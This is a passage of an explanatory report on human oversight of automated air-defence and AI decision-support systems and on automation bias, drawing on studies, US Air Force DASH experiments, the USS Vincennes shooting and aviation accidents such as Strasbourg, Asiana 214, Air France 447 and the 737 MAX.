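Phalanx, the gun that saved USS Gravely, has its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it fires at objects that are approaching fast enough and on a course that could hit the ship. It doesn't use IFF, so it would treat a friendly aircraft that met those criteria as a target. It also tracks its outgoing bullets by radar and corrects its aim, too quickly for a person to take part. The crew mainly decides when to enable automatic fire and when to hold it.

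Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors and gives the crew fewer decisions. Public accounts usually describe a soldier approving the launch, though some mention automatic operation, and Israel doesn't publish how often crews use each mode. The crew depends heavily on the predicted impact point, because if the software wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, they may never be asked to approve an interception.

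| System and setting | What the software does | What a person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and prepares the shot | Authorises it | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Also starts the engagement | Halts it if necessary | Launch |
| Aegis, rule that recommends | Matches tracks to the rule | Writes the rule and approves the shot | No launch |
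| Aegis, rule that fires | Matches tracks and launches | Writes the rule and can stop the shot | Launch |
| Phalanx, automatic | Searches, selects, aims and fires | Enables the mode and can hold fire | Gun fires |
| Iron Dome, with approval | Predicts impact points and proposes interceptions | Approves the launch | No launch |

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and concludes that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision. It argues that operators can exercise real control only if they understand how the system selects targets, know the wider situation and can question the system's output. The four systems it analyses in depth had all shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Such cases can show how supervision fails but not how often, and successful vetoes rarely leave a public record.

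### Where machine learning enters the chain

Older software mostly applies rules that engineers wrote, such as a speed threshold for classifying a track as a missile, while a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. In sensor fusion, it can learn which combinations of radar, infrared and other signals tend to come from the same object. It can also help missile defences separate warheads from decoys. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path above the atmosphere, so the software must look for differences in how they tumble, cool or reflect radar. Real examples of an enemy's decoys are scarce, and a model trained on simulated ones may fail when the enemy changes the design.

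The Pentagon is still seeking some of these abilities. A solicitation from its Defense Innovation Unit, due on 24 September 2026, calls for software that fuses radar, satellite and other data on space and missile threats. According to the solicitation, existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart. Military Times reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Five seconds is a small part of an intercontinental missile's flight, but it would use up most of the seven seconds available in the example of the ship and the faster sea-skimming missile.

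The software is also meant to attach a confidence score to each alert and to support anything from human analysis to automated action. The score helps an operator only if it matches how often alerts are correct, so that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90 per cent are right. A jammer or an unfamiliar missile can make alerts less reliable without lowering their scores.

In July 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian to bring AI into integrated air and missile defence. Northrop also builds IBCS, the US Army's command network, which lets Patriot launchers use tracks from other radars. BAE and Scale AI have a similar partnership. These announcements describe development plans and aren't evidence that a learned model now identifies targets or chooses shots in Patriot, IBCS or Aegis.

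### The DASH experiments

More public evidence exists on AI that recommends responses, mostly from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. The teams build tools for particular decisions and test them in simulated battles using unclassified data.

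In the first experiment, in April 2025, US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI, decisions came seven times faster and there were three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors comparable to human ones. Practice may account for some of the gain, because the AI run came second.

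The July 2025 experiment tested weapon-assignment tools from six companies and one military team. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent 10 seconds on each would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem, so in practice the operator relies on the software's ranking.

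The reported speed gains differ. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, reported a sixteen-fold increase. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude compared about 8 seconds with 16 minutes, a roughly 120-fold increase. The first figure may include the time people took to use the recommendations, but neither officer explained the difference.

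Claude also said that the options were not always viable. For example, a weapon with an infrared sensor was recommended for use in cloudy weather. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from another company's tool were valid, and Ohlund estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent.

In September 2025, people and decision-support tools planned complete courses of action, such as a strike with its refuelling and electronic support. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. However, these figures compare the best of several tools with people in general, and the gap would probably be narrower if the best tool were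 compared with the best crew.

The conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company with the best tool had reformatted it for its software beforehand. Human controllers added weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully model them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

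In May 2026 the Air Force joined three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, the next ranked the weapons for doing it, and the last added the supporting forces. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and, after a week of practice, completed five or six in that time with the tool. These figures come from only one team, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was still under way.

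Chaining tools saves the operator from moving results between them by hand, but it also passes errors from one tool to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. An operator who sees only the final plan may not be able to tell which tool went wrong.

The next DASH followed in July 2026, again with tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). Henley also describes mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement and software that measured the crews' work as it happened, but gives no speeds or error rates. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to the case of the silent jet,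 but evaluators would find it harder to score a recommendation as right or wrong.

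## Why operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, the operator does nothing because the software raises no alert, as when a crew overlooks a missile that the classifier has labelled as a bird. In an *error of commission*, the operator follows a wrong alert or instruction. Algorithm aversion leads operators to dismiss correct warnings, which may let a missile through.

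### How a helpful aid produces new errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work on automation bias, with NASA. In one experiment Skitka describes in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when the map or a gauge needed a response. Across 100 such events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

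Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events against 83.7 for the others, because the aid helped with the ordinary events. But their score was less than one point above the 88 that someone would have achieved by obeying the aid blindly, when attentive students with perfect instruments should have scored far higher.

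On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

*Complacency* means checking a system less as it proves reliable. Each check takes attention from something else, and after hundreds of correct alerts, the operator has rarely found an error by checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make operators less likely to catch the errors that remain.

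Automated advice can be worth using even when it causes some errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their error rate fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per cent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. The AI therefore misled the clinicians in fewer than 2 out of 100 readings, while their overall error rate fell by about 9 percentage points.

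### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

Air defence differs from many other uses of such software because real targets can be very rare. In the table, 1 track in 100 is hostile. The classifier catches 98 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

| Out of 10,000 tracks | Labelled hostile | Not labelled hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually hostile | 98 | 2 | 100 |
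| Friendly or civilian | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Suppose 1 track in 100 is hostile, and a classifier correctly labels 98 per cent of hostile tracks and 98 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 tracks, it labels 296 "hostile", and only 98 of those labels, or about 33 per cent, are right. If half the tracks were hostile, 98 per cent of the "hostile" labels would be right. An operator who has heard that the classifier is "98 per cent accurate" could easily assume that a "hostile" label is 98 per cent likely to be right, even when few tracks are hostile. For nine in ten "hostile" labels to be right when 1 track in 100 is hostile, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.11 per cent of the other tracks.

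Only 2 of the 9,704 tracks without a "hostile" label are hostile, so an operator who checked them all would examine about 4,850 for each attacker found. Operators can easily learn to be complacent because skipping a check almost never does harm, although a hostile track they miss may be a missile.

A crew using this classifier could learn both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. The classifier is nearly always right when it gives no alert, so the crew may stop searching for what it has missed. Two out of three alerts are false, so they may also start to dismiss alerts, including the real ones.

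### When a doubtful label justifies firing

A label that is probably wrong can still justify a shot if a missile that gets through would do enough damage. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, M the cost of failing to stop a hostile object, and F the cost of shooting down a friendly or civilian one. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Firing is therefore the better choice when

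p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false shot are equally harmful, the threshold for firing is 50 per cent and a 33 per cent label isn't enough. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false shot, the threshold drops to 9 per cent and the crew should fire. If a false shot is ten times as harmful as a miss, the crew needs to be 91 per cent sure. The 33 per cent label is enough when a miss is slightly more than twice as harmful as a false shot.

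In the formula, every shot hits. Allowing for misses does not change the threshold if the interceptor is as likely to hit a friendly aircraft as a hostile one, because the benefit and harm of firing shrink by the same proportion. The interceptor's price raises the threshold slightly.

Doctrine can set a threshold for firing without stating it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training document that requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not given the correct IFF response. In the earlier example of 1,000 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, only one in six of the aircraft that failed to reply correctly was hostile. Firing at all of them would make sense only if failing to fire at a hostile aircraft were more than five times as bad as firing at a friendly one.

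Operators show automation bias when they give a label more weight than it deserves, or fire without looking at evidence that was available in time. If the label later proves wrong, the decision to fire may still have been reasonable, given how likely the label was to be right and the consequences of firing or holding fire.

### What a human check adds

Crews can often look for more evidence before accepting or rejecting the advice. Whether this helps depends on where the evidence comes from.

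Before the classifier labels a track, the odds that the track is hostile are 1 to 99. The classifier labels 98 per cent of hostile tracks and 2 per cent of other tracks as hostile, so a hostile label raises the odds to 49 to 99, a probability of 33 per cent. The operator then asks another ship, whose separate sensor recognises 90 per cent of hostile objects and mistakes 10 per cent of others for hostile. If the other ship also reports a hostile object, the odds rise ninefold and the probability reaches 82 per cent. If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

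Applying this check to all 296 labels in the table would clear about 178 of the 198 friendly or civilian aircraft, but it would also wrongly clear about 10 of the 98 attackers. As before, whether the check is worth using depends on F and M.

An operator who instead rereads the speed and height on the screen sees the same hostile-looking figures that led the software to its label, and so agrees with it. The probability is still 33 per cent and all 198 false labels remain, but the crew may now feel that a person has confirmed the software's judgment. Rereading the data helps only if the software has misused or ignored part of it, for example by comparing a correct position with an outdated map of air corridors.

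Adding a second person doesn't automatically provide an independent check either. In another experiment with the same flight tasks, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the individuals did. Both groups often failed to use the gauges in front of them, which were accurate and independent of the instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Like most real crew members, the second students couldn't watch the gauges all the time, because they also had multiplication problems to solve.

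In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain found a similar problem when students chose which Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight to a new target. They gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one choice with the computer's ranking of the three best missiles and one without it. Half the students' briefings included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

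The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately overall. Their answers were significantly worse when the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence than when it was correct (p = 0.024). The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder, so the recommendation may not account for the whole difference. Still, the students had the kind of evidence that makes a human check worthwhile. In response, Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype, which listed only the missiles that could reach the target.

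### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Their task was closer to soldiers identifying aircraft than the students' gauge monitoring was. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice images with feedback, they classified ten more, with 10 seconds for each of the easier ones and 7 for the harder ones. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

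Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as mild aversion among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better-judged reliance among people who know a lot.

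However, these rates combine changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgment or more stubbornness. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice images, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, and much of the switching may therefore have been sensible.

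Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of trials and the civilians in 23 per cent. The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

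| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to the wrong answer after wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed to the right answer after correct AI advice (approximate) | 11% | 10% |

After wrong advice, the cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to change to the wrong answer. The difference held after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

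The evidence on rejecting correct advice is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', and conclude that the groups were equally averse. But only about half of each group's trials contained correct advice, so the figures would mean both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which the person's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

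The approximate figures in the table's last row come from the same counts, assuming that half the advice was correct. The two groups' figures are similar, but the cadets had fewer mistakes to fix. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the civilians about a fifth. This estimate is rough because the time limit made the real rounds harder than practice, but it suggests that the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to change their minds.

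It's less clear why the cadets did better. Their military training may explain it, but the academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, for a little course credit. The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets also judged still images, without the danger, fatigue or competing tasks that an experienced crew faces in combat. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice. Ten rounds in which the advice was wrong half the time also could not produce the complacency that comes from months with a reliable system.

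### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Patriot crews who shot down two allied jets in 2003 relied on wrong classifications. In 1988, a US Navy crew shot down an airliner even though their ship's computers held correct data about it.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that about seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner 9 miles away. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* also reports two missiles. All 290 people aboard died.

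Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* contrasts the ship's data tapes with reports from its combat information centre. On the tapes, the aircraft kept a nearly constant heading, climbed steadily and gained speed gradually. Its transponder continuously sent a Mode III code, the type civilian aircraft use. Crew members nevertheless reported a military Mode II code, which they associated with Iranian F-14s. A common explanation is that an operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

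The crew also came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The Navy's first public account repeated their version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account, which Admiral William Crowe gave, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
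|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Press reports on the investigation support a narrower claim. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, the radar did not malfunction and the operators misinterpreted their screens. Correct altitude readings do not amount to a recommendation to hold fire. Aversion would also require the crew to have understood the display and preferred their own judgment, but in the published accounts, crew members reported a descent as fact, apparently believing that the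 data showed one.

Stress explains this better. Fogarty concluded that stress from the clash with the boats may have played a major role, along with "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data". The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, the year before, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention intelligence warnings for that weekend. Once someone had reported an F-14, a descent fitted the attack the crew expected. People can make such mistakes without being under fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in a simulator sometimes "remembered" seeing expected cues that were not there.

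The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same flight path and civilian code and judged the aircraft non-hostile. Sides was not in the gunfight, which suggests that conditions aboard Vincennes caused the error. But a comparison of only two ships can't show whether the cause was stress or differences in equipment, training or command.

The display probably made the misreading easier. By most later accounts, the large Aegis screens showed an aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude as a number on a small separate display, and compare several readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Some later analysts add that the airliner's track number changed during the encounter and that the system gave the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. If someone looked up the old number, the crew received accurate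 data about that other aircraft and believed it described the airliner. That would be closer to automation bias than to aversion.

Rogers had several reports that seemed to confirm one another: a military code, a descent, a fighter's speed and no reply to the warnings. They justified less confidence than four independent clues would have, because the first three came from one team in one room who already expected an F-14, and an airliner's crew might not answer a warning for many innocent reasons. The crew of Sides could have provided an independent check, but they identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before Vincennes fired.

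## How operators lose track of what the automation is doing: evidence from civil aviation

The crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data about another aircraft. Airline pilots sometimes expect their own aircraft's autopilot to do one thing when its settings will make it do another.

### Why pilots lose track of the mode

An autopilot's mode determines which targets it follows, such as a height, a speed or a rate of climb, and how it follows them. Engine thrust, vertical path and horizontal path can each have their own modes. Some modes change without anyone pressing a button. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, if a pilot commands a climb too steep for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, the system switches to a climb mode that protects the speed.

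Building on earlier work with Charles Billings, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. These conditions reinforce one another. A pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change, and may never learn that it happened if the display barely marks it.

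Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly realise they have lost track of the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the height where they expected it to level off. By then they may have little time to recover. Pilots often miss mode changes even though the displays show them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes, although a green box briefly highlighted each one.

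Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested what pilots understood about the 737-300's automation. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown automated cockpits in service, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and mode changes.

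| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle at once, 16 did not mention it |
| Which two main throttle indications will appear during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| How would you leave approach mode once the aircraft is locked on to the runway's guidance beams? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
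| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew |

The first question matters because the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulled the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting it, the levers would move forward again. When the experimenters asked directly about the automatic throttle, three of the 16 realised that they had forgotten it, and two said they might hold the levers back by hand. The pilots only described what they would do, so the result is weaker evidence than a real aborted take-off, in which a pilot might feel the levers move.

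During the final descent, the experimenters also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depended on it disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

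Experienced pilots made fewer ordinary slips. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Pilots can fly for years without aborting a take-off at 40 knots, so routine flying may never correct a mistaken belief about it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro argues that pilots who don't understand the automation well enough need a different remedy from pilots who have too little information about its current state. Training can teach a pilot that the automatic throttle will push the levers forward. A pilot who already knows this but can't tell which throttle mode is active needs a clearer display.

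### Mode confusion as two state machines

Engineers can look for possible pilot confusion before the aircraft flies. They describe both the automation and the pilot's belief about it as *state machines*, each a set of states and rules for moving between them.

Let m be the machine's actual state and b the state the pilot believes it is in. An event e, such as pressing a button or nearing a selected height, moves the machine to f(m, e) and the belief to g(b, e). Applying events in every possible order from an agreed starting point gives all the pairs (m, b) that can arise. The design allows mode confusion if, for any of these pairs, some next event has a consequence the pilot does not expect:

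actual result(m, e) ≠ expected result(b, e)

A pilot's understanding of the automation can be much simpler than the automation itself. A hidden mode is harmless as long as it never changes the result of anything the pilot might do next.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this idea to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. Air traffic control had cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that height, which armed the autopilot's *capture* function to level the aircraft there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function because levelling off had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, so neither function was active to stop the climb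 at 5,000 feet.

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects it to stop at 5,000 ft? | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rate of climb | No | No | No |
| Captain arms capture | Rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captain adjusts rate of climb | Rate of climb | No | Yes | No |

In the third row, the pilot's belief omits a mode but still gives the right prediction until one ordinary action makes it wrong. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but then disarmed itself. The crew levelled off at about 5,500 feet, a height that air traffic control might have assigned to another aircraft.

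Rushby's software searched every order of events in a simplified model of the autopilot and found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. He then tested a proposed repair that kept the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its target. The search found a new mismatch, because telling the autopilot to hold its current height would now cancel the capture. Undoing that part of the repair exposed a third mismatch, involving a second press of the capture button during levelling-off. After one more change, the search found no mismatch in any of the seven states the model could reach.

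A better display could not have prevented the captain's input, because nobody can read a new indication in a tenth of a second, but it might have helped him notice the problem as the aircraft kept climbing. Changing the automation's logic would have eliminated the problem.

The method finds only conflicts with beliefs that an analyst has thought to model. Rushby also did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he says it omits problems such as overloaded attention. Still, the method takes little effort to add to simulator trials, which can cover only a few of the possible sequences.

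### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Eighty-seven of the 96 people aboard died. The crew had planned to approach from the other direction but changed plans late to avoid a delay. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the captain had 162 hours of experience on the A320 and the co-pilot 61.

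The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots used the same knob and display window to set either the angle of descent or its rate in feet per minute, and a separate button to switch between the two modes. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the FAA's review of the accident, the window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

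At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet of ground per minute, so on a 3.3-degree path it descends 14,700 × tan 3.3°, or about 850 feet, per minute. In the other mode, the same two digits produce a descent nearly four times as fast. For every 10 seconds in the wrong mode, the aircraft drops about 400 feet further below its intended path.

In the formal model, the pilot dials in 33 believing the machine is in angle mode when it is in rate mode. The actual aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The commission could not prove what happened, but it considered it quite probable that the crew had confused the modes or entered the wrong value, and very unlikely that the control unit had malfunctioned.

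The crew had about 45 seconds between the start of the descent and the crash. About 30 seconds in, the captain said they needed to watch the descent, but the aircraft kept descending. Both pilots had been concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, at a point where it should have been at 4,300 feet, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

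Poor teamwork contributed. The pilots had never flown together before, and they communicated little and left out required callouts. But the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) also blamed the cockpit design, which gave the pilots a clear map of the aircraft's horizontal position but no comparable picture of its vertical path. The investigators warned that other crews might check each other just as poorly, however well trained, and that a design should allow for this.

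### Asiana 214: a protection that was not active

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high, in clear weather. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected an autopilot mode that he expected to make the aircraft descend faster. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled speed.

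The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would stop the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it would have in most other modes. None of the pilots in the cockpit noticed that the mode had changed, and the engines stayed at idle. At 500 feet, about half a minute before impact, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots and was still dropping. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. By the time the crew tried to climb away, below 100 feet, the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

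The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the crew's mishandling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and the late attempt to climb away. It said that the complexity of the automation, and inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, contributed. Either a correct understanding of the hold mode or the habit of checking the speed would probably have been enough to prevent the accident, since the airspeed was on the display throughout.

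### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the normal protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

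The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The cues that followed were confusing. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and returned several times, and at times it showed nose-up commands. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the software treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

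The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard, but the crew had much less time than that to act usefully. France's accident investigation bureau found that the pilot's inputs took the aircraft out of its safe range of flight in less than a minute. It also found that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the right procedure and never recognised the stall.

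Unlike the Asiana pilots, this crew got a clear signal that the autopilot had disconnected. But they still had to work out why, which readings to trust and how the controls now behaved, at night and with alarms sounding. Woods and Sarter call the general problem escalation: the worse the trouble, the more information people have to process, so awkward automation adds the most work when crews are least able to handle it.

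### Boeing 737 MAX: a function the crew did not know about

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s at steep angles to the airflow. When a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the *stabiliser*, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switches, it could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the flight manual.

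On 29 October 2018 the active sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it repeatedly. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. That crew had used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing instructed after the first crash. At high speed they couldn't move the stabiliser far enough by hand, and MCAS acted again when power returned.

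Indonesian investigators found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, missing information in the manuals, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB examined those assumptions and found that Boeing had tested unintended stabiliser movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Pilots who recognise one fault within seconds in a test may take much longer when several warnings occur at once.

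The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in a spare seat, cut power to the motor and landed safely. A crew could therefore stop the function without knowing it existed, but only if they recognised the pattern in time. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues recommend that designers who depart from a system's established philosophy explain the change to existing users. Pilots moving to the MAX from older 737s received no such explanation of MCAS.

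### Changes in design, training and certification

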